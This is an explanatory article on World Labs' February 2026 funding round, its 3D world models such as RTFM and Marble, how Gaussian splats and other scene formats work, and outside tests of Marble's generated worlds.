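# World Labs' $1 billion funding round of February 2026: the company, its world models and its sale to AMD

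## World models and 3D scenes: the background

World Labs, now part of the chipmaker AMD, builds AI models that generate and simulate three-dimensional scenes. On 18 February 2026, World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion in new funding to develop these models for storytelling, robotics, scientific discovery and other uses. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who built the image dataset ImageNet, had founded the company two years earlier with three colleagues. The investors included AMD, its rival Nvidia and the design-software maker Autodesk, which put in $200 million according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). TechNode's *AMD agrees to acquire Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2 billion* (2026) reported that AMD agreed in September to buy the company for about $8.2 billion in stock, and Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026)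 reported that the purchase was completed in November.

### What a world model does

A world model is an AI model that represents an environment and can generate it, reconstruct it or predict how it changes. Companies use the term loosely and in different senses, which led Hawke (2026) to call for a better taxonomy in *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, a post for World Labs' rival Odyssey.

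The technical meaning of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) describes the basic loop. An agent, which can be a person, a robot or a piece of software, takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, meaning all the objects in it and their positions, speeds and other properties. The agent sees the state only through observations, such as the pixels from a camera, and uses them to choose its next action.

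Suppose a camera looks at a table, turns to face the window and then turns back. While the camera faces the window, the table is missing from the observation but is still part of the state. When the camera turns back, the table should be in the same spot, with the same cup and the same scratch on it. A model that only produces plausible pictures can fail by showing a realistic but different table.

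A language model learns patterns in text. Given a written description of the room, it can answer correctly that the table is still there. But a world model has to determine which pixels a camera should record from a particular angle, and the words "a wooden table by the wall" don't specify them because they fit countless tables.

Video generators produce pixels, and many are diffusion transformers. During training, developers add random noise to images or clips, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. A text prompt or starting image guides each step. A transformer is a type of network that divides the picture into patches and computes, for each patch, how much information to use from each of the others. Because the network can process all the patches of a short clip together, it has a good chance of keeping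 an object such as a table consistent from the first frame to the last.

Longer or interactive video usually calls for autoregressive generation, in which the model produces output piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before it. Language models write this way, one word or part of a word at a time. Interactive video needs this approach because the user's camera movements aren't known in advance. Developers can use diffusion to make each frame and autoregression to generate the frames in sequence.

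World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) describes the extreme version of such a system as a mapping from history and action to the next frame. In that version, the table exists only in past frames and in the temporary numbers inside the network. If the frames that showed the table have dropped out of the model's memory by the time the camera turns back, the model has to generate a new one.

World Labs prefers to generate the scene once, as explicit 3D data, and let graphics software draw it from the camera's viewpoint. The table has stored coordinates, so it is still there when the camera returns, however long that takes. A designer can also open the scene in another program and move the table. World Labs sells a product that works this way, so it has a commercial interest in arguing against frame-by-frame generation. Li wrote in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) that AI-generated videos "often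 lose coherence after a few seconds", but that remark is a year old, and a video model with a long enough memory can keep the table in place without any 3D data. Explicit scenes also have weaknesses. They preserve mistakes along with everything else, and a scene that records only shape and colour contains no information about what happens when someone pushes the table.

Li calls the larger goal spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Her everyday examples include parking a car by judging the narrowing gap to the curb. She says a world model that provides this ability should generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, and output the next state of the world when given an action. A static 3D scene meets these requirements only in part.

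### Four ways to store a scene

The format of explicit 3D data largely determines how good the scene looks, how fast a computer can draw it and whether a physics simulator can use it.

The simplest format is a point cloud, a long list of points that each have a position and usually a colour. Laser scanners and structure-from-motion both produce point clouds directly. Structure-from-motion matches features across overlapping photographs, mainly to work out the camera pose (position and direction) for each one, and yields a sparse set of 3D points along the way. Point clouds stay close to the measurements, but a point has no size. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) point out in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* that simple drawings of point clouds have holes. For example, a viewer who walks up to a table starts to see the floor through it.

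A mesh replaces the loose points with a surface of connected triangles. Games and physics simulators normally use meshes, and graphics chips draw them quickly. A flat table top needs only two triangles, while a houseplant may need many thousands. But according to *Geometry and Perception Guided Gaussians for Multiview-consistent 3D Generation* (2025), meshes and other classic formats are difficult to optimise during training and lack flexibility in their topology, which is roughly the way the parts connect. For example, a program can make a square table top round by sliding the corners of the triangles, but it can't open a hole for a cable that way.

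A neural radiance field, or NeRF, represents a scene as a neural network rather than a list of parts. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. To draw one pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along the ray and blends the outputs. Training adjusts the network until its images match a set of photographs. The images can look photographic, including highlights that shift with the viewing angle, and the network takes up little storage.

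*From Fields to Splats* (Ahmad, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists three drawbacks of this method: slow rendering, training that often takes minutes to hours, and a strong dependence on accurate camera poses. Editing is also hard because no particular number in the network represents a single object, such as a table. The scene can be converted into a mesh, but the result often looks coarse and lacks fine detail, according to *2D Triangle Splatting for Direct Differentiable Mesh Training* (2025).

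Gaussian splats are intermediate between meshes and NeRFs. Kerbl and colleagues introduced them as a way to draw photographic scenes in real time. A scene consists of millions of splats, each a small, semi-transparent ellipsoid that is most opaque at its centre and fades outwards along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The file records each splat's centre, size along three axes, rotation, opacity and colour, which can vary with the viewing angle.

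To draw the scene, the software projects every ellipsoid onto the image as a flat ellipse, sorts the splats by distance and blends the ones that overlap each pixel:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1-\alpha_j)$$

Here C is the final colour of the pixel, and the splats are numbered from 1 (nearest the camera) to N (farthest). Splat i has colour c_i and opacity α_i at this pixel, where α_i is its stored opacity multiplied by the height of the bell curve there. A splat with a stored opacity of 0.9 whose centre lies one standard deviation from the pixel has an α of about 0.55. The product at the end is the fraction of the splat's light that passes through the splats in front of it.

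Take three splats with opacities at the pixel of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, starting with the nearest:

- The nearest splat has nothing in front of it, so its weight is 0.6. It lets 0.4 of the light from behind through.
- The middle splat gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Together these two splats let 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through.
- The farthest splat gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- The background gets the remaining 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

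If the splats are red, green and blue from front to back, the pixel comes out mostly red, even though the blue splat is by far the most opaque. Reversing the order changes the weights to 0.9 for blue, 0.05 for green and 0.03 for red, leaving 0.02 for the background. This is why the software has to sort the splats again when the viewpoint changes. When a scene contains several objects, the software also has to sort all their splats together. Otherwise, according to World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (2026), the objects look pasted over one another.

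The formula also makes splats easy to fit to photographs, because every quantity in it changes smoothly. For example, raising the nearest splat's opacity from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the middle splat's weight from 0.200 to 0.195. An optimiser can therefore calculate which small adjustments would bring the pixel closer to the photograph.

Kerbl and colleagues begin with the sparse points from structure-from-motion and place a splat at each one. They draw the scene from the pose of a real photograph, measure the difference between the two pictures and adjust the splats to reduce it. Every 100 rounds, the program also copies small splats where the scene lacks detail, splits large ones that cover too much, and deletes those that have become almost transparent. The real scenes in their tests ended up with one to five million splats.

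They compared the method with Mip-NeRF360, the NeRF with the best image quality at the time. These are the averages for one of their three sets of scenes. The last row gives a standard measure of how closely a picture matches a real photograph not used in training, and higher is better.

| | Mip-NeRF360 | Gaussian splats |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 48 hours | about 42 minutes |
| Frames drawn per second | 0.06 | 134 |
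| Size of the stored scene | 8.6 MB | 734 MB |
| Match to unseen photographs (decibels) | 27.69 | 27.21 |

The splats were only slightly less accurate on this measure and drew pictures about 2,000 times faster, but they took about 85 times as much storage. Engineers have since cut the storage considerably. World Labs says ten million splats take up to 2.3 GB in the original file format and 200 to 250 MB in a compressed one. Most consumer devices can still draw only one to five million splats smoothly, so very large scenes need extra techniques.

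Splats do badly where the photographs show little. Kerbl and colleagues found stretched and blotchy shapes in such regions, and noted that other methods struggle there too. Their method reconstructs a real place from images of it, so it lacks information about surfaces that no image shows, such as the underside of a table. Some newer networks skip the slow fitting and predict splats directly from a few pictures. Ahmad and colleagues describe one, Splatt3R, that needs only two. A generative world model also invents the parts that no picture shows.

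Another limitation, which matters more for robotics, is that a cloud of soft ellipsoids, or splats, has no definite surface. A simulator needs one to work out where a falling cup meets the table. Developers usually get one by calculating depth from many viewpoints and merging the results into a mesh. Marble, World Labs' first product, can export scenes as splats or meshes. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), splats are the highest-fidelity version of its scenes, and simplified "collider" meshes are available for coarse physics.

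Even a good reconstruction of a surface doesn't capture an object's weight or friction, or whether a drawer opens. *Reconstructing 4D Spatial Intelligence* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts reconstruction methods into five levels. The first recovers depth and camera pose, the second the objects in the scene, the third motion, the fourth interactions between objects and people, and the fifth physical laws such as gravity and friction. A static splat scene belongs on the second level, while a robot that has to learn how hard to push a table needs a fifth-level reconstruction.

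### How a funding round sets a price

Young companies like World Labs usually pay for their research by selling new shares to investors in a series of rounds. In a priced round, the company and its investors agree on a price per share. The pre-money valuation is that price multiplied by the number of existing shares, and the post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

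Suppose a company has 90 million shares and sells 10 million new ones at $10 each. It raises $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $900 million and a post-money valuation of $1 billion. The new investors own 10% of the company, which is their investment divided by the post-money valuation. The earlier shareholders' stake falls from 100% to 90%, even though they sold no shares.

A valuation of this kind can overstate a company's worth because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share, even though new investors commonly get better terms than founders and employees, such as the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. Private companies also do not have to disclose their valuations. Reuters noted that World Labs did not disclose one in February 2026, so the $1 billion is not enough to work out how much of the company the investors received.

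Investors also differ in what they want. A fund manager such as Fidelity, which took part in the round, invests mainly to sell its shares later at a profit, while a strategic investor also wants a business or technical tie. In *Investing in World Labs* (2026), AMD explained its stake by pointing to a coming shift towards interactive 3D environments and real-world simulation, both of which need a great deal of computing. Autodesk became an adviser to World Labs as well as a shareholder. Strategic investors can bring customers and expertise. They may also reasonably pay more than the shares alone would justify, so a high price in a round full of them is weaker evidence that the company will make money on its own.

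## 2024 to autumn 2025: the founding, the first $230 million and the first models

### Four founders

Fei-Fei Li started World Labs in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner. All four had spent their careers working on different aspects of how computers interpret or draw scenes.

In 2006 Li created ImageNet, a collection of millions of images labelled with the objects in them. Researchers used it to build AlexNet, an early image-recognition program. *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) describes AlexNet as a key predecessor of modern AI models. A company that wants to generate 3D scenes has a similar data problem, since most of the available training material is flat pictures and video. In *What's In a World?*, Casado and Wang (2024) gave Li's expertise in data as one reason for backing the company.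 They are partners at Andreessen Horowitz, one of its first investors, so their praise of the founders also serves to justify their own investment.

Johnson earned a doctorate in Li's lab, became a professor at the University of Michigan and did some of the early work on style transfer, in which a neural network repaints a photograph in the style of a chosen painting. Mildenhall created neural radiance fields, a method of storing a scene as a neural network. In 2021 Lassner wrote Pulsar, a program that draws scenes made of spheres, two years before the closely related Gaussian splats appeared. He had also led research teams at Meta and Epic Games. Lassner later announced his departure because of an injury, according to Machine Heart's *World Labs Unveils Three 3D Generation Papers While Co‑Founder Announces Departure*.

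The exact founding date is unclear. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, put the launch in April 2024, but Rubloff wrote in *World Labs Announced* that the company had existed since at least early January. Li's partial leave from Stanford also began then, according to PYMNTS's *Fei-Fei Li’s Mysterious AI Startup World Labs Achieves Unicorn Status*. The founders may have started work in January and formally set up the company in April.

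### The first $230 million

World Labs announced itself and $230 million in funding on 13 September 2024. Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Radical Ventures led the investment. The company then had 20 employees and planned to release its first product in 2025, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*.

World Labs raised the $230 million in more than one round, and press reports from that summer don't fully agree on the amounts. In July, SiliconANGLE relayed a report that the company had raised about $100 million over two rounds, the second at a valuation of more than $1 billion. In August, TechCrunch reported in *NEA led a $100M round into Fei-Fei Li’s new AI startup* that the rounds were two months apart and that the later one alone was $100 million. Best of AI's summary of that report, *NEA led a $100M round into Fei-Fei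 Li's new AI startup* (2024), listed Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures as investors in the earlier round.

If TechCrunch's figure is right, the remaining $130 million came from the earlier round and any investors who joined between August and the September announcement.

Verdict's *World Labs raises $230m funding* listed AMD's venture arm among the investors in September 2024. AMD wrote in March 2026 that it had first invested in World Labs' "Series B", so that round must have been part of the $230 million. Startups usually label their main rounds with letters, beginning with Series A, so the Series B was most likely the round that NEA led, and the earlier round the Series A.

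World Labs declined to disclose its valuation, so the figure of more than $1 billion comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. That valuation equals about $50 million per employee. The company had no product, so investors were paying for the founders' reputations and a plan.

Two of the three lead investors also knew Li well. Li was a scientific partner at Radical Ventures and had advised Andreessen Horowitz on AI many times. Casado had known Li for nearly two decades and spent part of his time in World Labs' offices. Because of these ties, both firms knew the founders better than most investors would, but they are also less independent judges of the company. Neither firm led the round that produced the billion-dollar valuation, which was led by NEA.

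The other backers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the venture arms of the software companies Adobe and Databricks. Three competing chipmakers were already investors. Verdict named the venture arms of AMD and Nvidia, and The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single photos, with limitations* added Intel, citing Reuters. SiliconANGLE expected World Labs to spend a sizable part of its money on computing infrastructure, so all three could hope to sell it chips.

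Casado and Wang expected the technology to be useful first in design, games, visual effects and virtual reality, and later in robotics. World Labs aimed its first public results at the visual uses.

### December 2024: a scene from one picture

On 2 December 2024 World Labs published a collection of 3D scenes on its website, each generated from a single image. Visitors could move around the scenes in a browser using a keyboard and mouse. The Decoder reported that the company had made the starting images with AI image generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E. A user could therefore turn a written description into a picture, and then turn the picture into a scene.

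In its announcement, quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘Something Previously Impossible’*, World Labs argued that working in 3D "improves control and consistency" compared with generating images or video. The camera effects in its demonstrations illustrate this control, and both of the following require software to know how far away each part of the scene is. Adjustable depth of field keeps objects at one distance sharp and blurs the rest. In a dolly zoom, the camera moves backwards while the lens zooms in. Zooming in on a flat picture enlarges everything equally, but a dolly zoom keeps the main subject the same size while the background appears to move closer.

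McKay noted in *World Labs' AI System Can Generate a 3D World from an Image* that the scenes also stayed the same when a visitor looked away and back. This was an advantage over some systems of the time. The Decoder compared the demonstrations with Oasis, a Minecraft-style game from the startups Decart and Etched that generated images one after another at 20 frames per second. Oasis players could jump and pick up objects, but a player who turned around might find an entirely different landscape.

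World Labs achieved this stability only in very small worlds. The Decoder found that users could move only a few virtual metres before they hit an invisible barrier. Notebookcheck got an "out-of-bounds" message after a few steps in any direction, and described the scenes as flat and not entirely 3D. Objects sometimes merged into one another.

World Labs published no technical description, but much of the problem probably comes from starting with a single picture. A picture with a 90-degree field of view covers only a quarter of the circle around the camera, so the system has to make up the other three quarters, as well as whatever the objects in the picture hide. Mistakes in the hidden parts become visible after a few steps forward, when the back of the sofa and the floor behind it come into view. A barrier keeps visitors close to the original viewpoint, the only one for which the system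 had real information.

The demonstrations showed that World Labs could turn some pictures into stable 3D scenes, but not how often the system succeeded, because the company chose the examples, offered no software for outsiders to try and released no benchmark results. Others were working on the same problem. The Decoder pointed to WonderWorld, a system introduced that autumn, which had cut the time to generate a 3D scene from hours to ten seconds.

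World Labs published its next update, *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds*, nine months later, on 16 September 2025. It showed larger scenes with cleaner geometry and more varied styles. The company also let a limited group of users generate their own scenes in a test version of Marble, and promised exploration with "no time limits, no morphing, no inconsistency". Because the scenes were stored as 3D data, visitors could explore them for as long as they liked, but only within a finite area.

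### October 2025: a scene made of frames

A month later, World Labs released a research preview of its Real-Time Frame Model, which generates video as the user moves, without building an explicit 3D scene (*RTFM*, 2025). The company had argued for generating in 3D but was now also testing this frame-by-frame method. Rubloff, in *World Labs Announces RealTime Frame Model (RTFM)*, stressed that the model uses neither Gaussian splats nor radiance fields.

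RTFM is an autoregressive diffusion transformer that World Labs trained on a large collection of videos. It takes one or more images of a place, each with a camera pose, and generates an image of the place from a new pose that the user chooses.

The important step is how information gets from the old frames to the new one. The network converts every patch of a frame into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It stores these in what engineers call a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new frame. Each patch of the new frame then produces a list of its own, the query. In the standard form of this calculation, which is known as attention, the new patch receives a weighted average of the stored values:

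$$o = \sum_{j} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here o is the information passed to the new patch, q is its query, k_j and v_j are the key and value of stored patch j, and d is the length of the query and key lists. The better a key matches the query, the larger its weight. If there are only two stored patches, with scores (the exponents in the formula) of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the new patch depends mostly on the better match. If the user turns back towards a table, for example, patches from earlier views of the table should score highly.

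The formula resembles the one for drawing splats, since both compute a weighted sum. Geometric rules written by a programmer set the weights for splats, while training determines them in RTFM, so World Labs calls the model a learned renderer. The network learns to draw reflections and shadows from the many examples in its training videos, without programmed rules for them.

RTFM has to generate much more of a new picture from a single input image than from many. With many views of a room, most of what the picture should contain is already visible in them, so the model mainly has to reconstruct it.

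#### Poses as a memory

A world stored as frames takes up more data the longer it runs. World Labs estimated that a simple application of current video methods to interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second would produce over 100,000 tokens (small units of data, such as image patches) per second. That is over 360 million tokens an hour. If every new frame had to draw on all of them, each frame would take more computation than the last, and the developers would eventually have to discard old frames to keep up.

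RTFM avoids this by storing each frame with its camera pose. To generate a new frame, the system retrieves frames from nearby poses and gives the network only those. World Labs calls this "context juggling" because the set of frames in use changes as the user moves.

Imagine a user who walks through a large house for an hour at 20 frames per second, which leaves 72,000 frames in storage. The user then returns to the table in the first room. An ordinary model might use the most recent frames, which show the attic. RTFM would instead retrieve frames recorded near the table, even though they are an hour old. If it retrieves ten, the new frame takes about as much work as it would have after the first minute. (The numbers are only an illustration; World Labs described the speed as "interactive" and gave no frame rate.)

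World Labs claimed on this basis that users could interact with RTFM forever "and the world will never be forgotten". Retrieval removes the main reason for forgetting, but the claim goes further than the published evidence. The company released a public demonstration but no measurements of how closely a revisited place matches the original.

The system is also likely to make some errors. Each pose records the camera's position, but the data don't include the table's. If two stored frames show the table at slightly different sizes, the system has no 3D model to correct them with. A mistake in a generated frame can also carry over into later frames that use it as input. Nearby frames are sometimes useless too, because two cameras can be close together but on opposite sides of a wall.

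#### One chip, and no moving objects

RTFM ran a persistent, interactive world on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres. World Labs had set this as a target from the start and reached it partly through distillation, in which developers train a model to reproduce the output of another that needs more computing power. Fitting RTFM on one chip was a considerable engineering result, given the company's estimate of what the simple approach would need.

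RTFM needs the data-centre chip for as long as the user keeps moving, whereas an ordinary browser could draw the scenes of December 2024 once the system had generated them. World Labs accepted this because it expects computing to keep getting cheaper. It cited "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that simple methods able to use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human design. On that view, networks that learn everything from video will eventually beat hand-written 3D formats. Whether this happens depends on costs and on what customers want to do with the result, neither of which the preview could settle.

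According to World Labs (2026), the company began a technical partnership with AMD in 2025 to train and run its models on AMD's chips. However, it presented RTFM running on a chip from Nvidia, AMD's main rival.

RTFM's worlds were static. A user could move the camera around a table but couldn't push the table, although Oasis already let players pick things up. World Labs listed moving scenes and interaction as future extensions. RTFM also produced only pictures, with no scene for a designer to edit and no surfaces for a simulator to use. World Labs kept to explicit 3D scenes for Marble, which it opened to the public in November 2025.

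## Marble, the first product: how it makes a 3D world and where it fails

World Labs opened Marble to the public on 12 November 2025, after two months of testing with a limited group. Marble is a web application that turns text, photographs, video or a rough 3D layout into a scene users can explore, edit and download. Visitors to the December 2024 scenes hit a barrier after a few virtual metres. Marble's worlds are larger and users can extend them, but quality still falls with distance from the starting point.

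### From a prompt to a world

Marble first converts the user's input into a panorama, a picture that shows every direction from one point. It then converts the panorama into a 3D world made of Gaussian splats. World Labs' *Pricing* page for developers lists a separate charge for each stage. A user who already has a panorama, for example from a 360-degree camera, can skip the first stage.

The types of input differ mainly in how much Marble has to invent. With a text prompt, Marble invents all the visual details, while a single image shows it only what is in front of the camera. With several images, the user can label each one as front, back, left or right, and Marble fills the gaps between them. A short video works best if the camera turns through a full circle. World Labs recommends a panorama to users who want the most control over the layout. However, even a panorama shows only the nearest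 surface in each direction, so Marble still has to invent what is hidden behind those surfaces.

Users can also edit the panorama before Marble builds anything in 3D, according to World Labs' *Create & edit*. They select an area, describe the change in words and get a new picture in about 20 seconds. In the company's examples, kitchen counters turn into black granite and the back wall of a room becomes a stage. It makes sense to catch mistakes at this point, because a full world takes about five minutes. The price of an edit rose from 50 to 150 credits in December 2025, when the company moved the feature to a better model, according to World Labs' *Release notes*.

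Once a world exists, the user can select a region and have Marble generate more content there, which takes about five more minutes. This makes the world bigger and can also repair weak spots. World Labs acknowledged at the launch that some regions break down into artifacts, and that the back of a table or the far corner of a room may be less crisp than the centre. For very large spaces, users can place several finished worlds side by side in a tool called Composer, which World Labs used to build a long train.

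Users can export finished worlds from Marble as splats, meshes or video. For a video, the user sets an exact camera path, and Marble can then "enhance" the result by adding detail and movement, such as chimney smoke or flowing water. This movement appears only in the video, not in the 3D world.

### Chisel: a layout without a style

A floor plan is hard to describe in words, so Chisel, an experimental mode of Marble, lets users build one from simple boxes and planes or import existing 3D objects. They then describe the style in a text prompt. A few blocks and walls can become a modern art museum with wooden floors, and a different prompt gives the same layout a completely different look. Marble also restyles imported objects to match the rest of the scene.

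World Labs hasn't explained how Chisel works internally, but its documentation contains two clues. It lists a generation time of about 30 seconds for making a panorama from a "3D structure", so Chisel layouts evidently go through a panorama like every other input. The developer interface also has a function called "Depth to RGB", which World Labs describes as generating a colour panorama from a depth panorama, in which each pixel records a distance.

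Ordinary graphics software can calculate a depth panorama from boxes and planes. Suppose a user puts a waist-high box two metres from the camera. The panorama records the box's outline and distance but not its material, so the box could become a stone plinth or a kitchen cabinet, depending on the prompt. This would separate layout from style, as World Labs advertises. The drawback would be that a second box hidden behind the first wouldn't appear in the panorama.

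### What World Labs has kept to itself

The public documentation covers Marble's inputs, stages, prices and file formats, but gives much less detail about the model. TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025) noted during the test phase that the company had not disclosed the architecture, and treated the export of Gaussian splats as the best available clue. The launch post two months later also left out the architecture, along with the model's size, a description of the training data and an explanation of how a flat panorama becomes a 3D scene.

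Rival developers have published methods that show how this last step could work. *HY-World 2.0* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that also starts with a panorama, which takes 15 seconds to make. The software plans a route for a virtual camera through the scene (182 seconds) and generates pictures along that route (286 seconds). It then works out the 3D shapes in those pictures and aligns them (102 seconds), and fits splats to the result (127 seconds). Fitting the splats is close to the method that Kerbl and colleagues use for real photographs, except that an AI model has made the pictures. The whole process takes 712 seconds, or about 12 minutes.

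In *WorldGen* (2025), a paper on their own scene generator, Meta researchers call it a "reasonable guess" that Marble, too, generates new views outward from a single viewpoint. If so, that would explain why its worlds blur far from the starting point. Images generated farther from that point depend less on the user's input and more on earlier generated images. If two images show the edge of a table in different places, the splats have to fit both, and the edge blurs.

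### One photograph of a kitchen

Suppose a user uploads a square photograph of a kitchen with a 90-degree field of view in both directions. The photograph fills one of the six faces of an imaginary cube around the camera, and Marble has to generate the other five to complete the panorama.

The photograph records the colour of the worktop but not how far away it is, so Marble has to estimate the distances. It also has to invent whatever the table and cupboards hide. The photograph doesn't settle the kitchen's size either, because a doll's-house kitchen photographed from close up can look just like a full-sized one. Since January 2026 Marble has scaled its exports roughly to real-world units, so the worktop should come out at about the right height.

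The table combines the prices for developers with the estimated times for the web application. World Labs sells 1,250 credits for a dollar.

| Step | Time | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panorama from the photograph | about 30 seconds | 80 credits ($0.06) | a picture of 2,560 × 1,280 pixels |
| 3D world from the panorama | about 5 minutes | 1,500 credits ($1.20) | about 2 million splats, plus a lighter version with 500,000 |
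| High-quality mesh (optional) | up to 1 hour | 3,500 credits ($2.80) | one mesh with 600,000 triangles and image textures, another with 1 million coloured triangles |

The kitchen therefore costs about $1.26 as splats and $4.06 with the high-quality mesh. Based on World Labs' general figures, the splat file would be 40 to 50 MB compressed and up to 460 MB uncompressed. The textured mesh is typically 100 to 200 MB. Marble also provides a collider, a simple mesh of 100,000 to 200,000 triangles that takes up 3 to 4 MB. In a game, the player sees the splats, and the invisible collider stops the player from walking through the worktop.

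A cheaper draft of the same kitchen costs 230 credits, or about 18 cents, and takes 20 seconds once the panorama is made. Web users pay by subscription instead. They can generate worlds for free, but World Labs' *Exporting from Marble* states that any export requires a paid plan, and high-quality meshes and commercial rights require the more expensive Pro plan.

In practice the waits have sometimes been longer. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a user study of Marble, recorded 8 to 16 minutes per world, depending on the prompt and how busy the system was. UploadVR's *Marble Turns An Image Into A WebXR Volumetric Scene In Minutes* reported that the high-quality mesh took hours. World Labs says it keeps working on speed, so its current estimates may be for a faster system than the one these users tried.

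The file sizes also suggest how much detail survives. The panorama spreads 360 degrees over 2,560 pixels, so the photograph's 90 degrees take up only 640. Most phones take pictures several times wider than that. If the second stage works from the panorama at this resolution, the label on a jar at the back of the kitchen could be unreadable before Marble places any splats. The number of splats is probably less of a problem. Tencent's researchers cut their own scenes from 6 million splats to about 1.4 million, and the match to test pictures fell only from 25.18 to 25.02 decibels.

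### Worlds on demand, and a way to show them

World Labs opened Marble to other software on 21 January 2026 with the World API (*Announcing the World API*, 2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A developer's program sends a prompt, such as World Labs' example "A mystical forest with glowing mushrooms", and immediately receives an identification number for the job. It then checks back until the world is ready, about five minutes later.

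Each user can start generating about six worlds a minute, according to World Labs' *Rate limits*. At that rate, a program could turn 360 photographs into 360 worlds in an hour for about $455. This is useful to developers who want to test a robot in many different simulated rooms, but less so to a film director who needs one good set. World Labs named robotics as one of three main uses, along with immersive media and architecture.

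World Labs gives away a renderer called Spark, which draws splats in an ordinary web browser so that people without 3D software can view the worlds. It works with Three.js, a widely used library for 3D graphics on the web. Because Spark is open source, developers can build it into their own sites.

The first version of Spark suited single worlds better than very large ones. Three joined Marble worlds contain about six million splats, more than most consumer devices can draw smoothly. Spark 2.0, which World Labs described in its April 2026 post on streaming, stores the scene at several levels of detail. It draws a distant building with a few large splats and replaces them with many small ones as the viewer approaches. It also keeps only the parts it needs in memory and loads others over the internet as the viewer moves. Product Hunt's *Spark 2.0* describes a scene of San Francisco's Coit Tower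 that runs interactively in a browser with over 40 million splats, about as many as 20 Marble worlds. The company is aiming for more than 100 million.

### Versions 1.1 and 1.1 Plus

World Labs added two models to Marble on 2 April 2026 and announced them five days later. In the announcement, which Li (2026) reposted, the company promised better lighting and contrast from Marble 1.1 and "a major reduction in visual artifacts", but gave no measurements. *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus* (Rubloff) describes Marble 1.1 as the new default. It costs the same as the original model, now called 1.0.

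Marble 1.1 Plus makes larger worlds, but the user doesn't choose the size. According to World Labs' *Models*, the model extends the world automatically "when possible", which adds up to 1,500 credits to the price, depending on how much space it adds. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the extra charge was 300 credits for each of up to five "dynamic cubes".

World Labs has published what customers paid for these worlds up to 25 June 2026, and the prices give some indication of how often the extension worked. For worlds made from one ordinary photograph, the median price was $1.264, which is also the minimum, so at least half of these requests produced no extra space that World Labs charged for. At least a quarter cost the maximum, $2.464. 1.1 Plus therefore usually either made a world of ordinary size or extended it as far as it could. Some of the smaller worlds may be fine,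 because a photograph of a closed bathroom, for example, shows no space to extend into. But a customer who needs a large world can't count on getting one at the first attempt.

World Labs released Marble's successor, Atlas, on 12 November 2026. The company's home page still showed projects built with Marble afterwards.

### Outside tests of the generated worlds

Three research teams have compared Marble directly with their own systems. All three found that it produces attractive scenes that deteriorate away from the starting view. None gave Marble a numerical score, so their evidence is pictures they selected themselves.

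Meta's researchers made the earliest of these comparisons, in November 2025. They generated a medieval village with WorldGen, rendered one view from its centre and gave that picture to Marble. Marble's version looked good near the original viewpoint but degraded once the camera moved about three to five metres away. WorldGen's village stayed consistent across about 50 by 50 metres.

The test favoured WorldGen, which plans a whole layout before it generates any objects, while Marble had to infer the village from one picture. The researchers acknowledged that a direct comparison was difficult and that Marble's scenes looked more photorealistic, because splats can capture complex light effects that WorldGen's textured meshes don't. The figure of three to five metres is still useful. That distance is enough to turn around and take a few steps in a kitchen, but not to reach the next house in a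 village square.

Tencent's test addressed the objection that Marble had too little information. The researchers gave Marble and HY-World 2.0 the same panoramas and, in a second comparison, the same ordinary photographs. They reported severe blurring and missing geometry in Marble's worlds when the viewpoint changed a lot. More surprisingly, although such a system has to invent what the input doesn't show, such as the back of a car, Marble also departed from the input in regions that the panorama showed clearly.

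The same problem appeared when Marble received several photographs of one place. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ABot-3DWorld 0*, compared it with a system they had built for a consumer map service. Given a set of photographs or a casual video, Marble seemed to discard much of what the images showed and to invent more than it needed to. They also saw blind spots where the input covered little, and blur on fine structures. Their system looked sharper on signs and reflective water, among other things.

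The paper does give scores for the comparison between its own system and HY-World 2.0. Its system scored higher on one automatic measure of visual appeal (5.49 to 5.31) but slightly lower on another measure of image quality (4.04 to 4.08). Pictures alone are weak evidence because a few well-chosen ones could have made either system look better. The paper also describes Marble as especially strong indoors but limited in its coverage of city-scale scenes.

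The blur is almost certainly real, even though all three teams had an interest in making Marble look worse than their own work. They found it independently with different inputs, and World Labs describes something similar in its own documentation. Nobody has measured how common it is. It's also unclear how much remains, because Meta and Tencent tested Marble before version 1.1 came out. *ABot-3DWorld 0* appeared three months after that release and still reported blur, so the new version probably didn't eliminate it.

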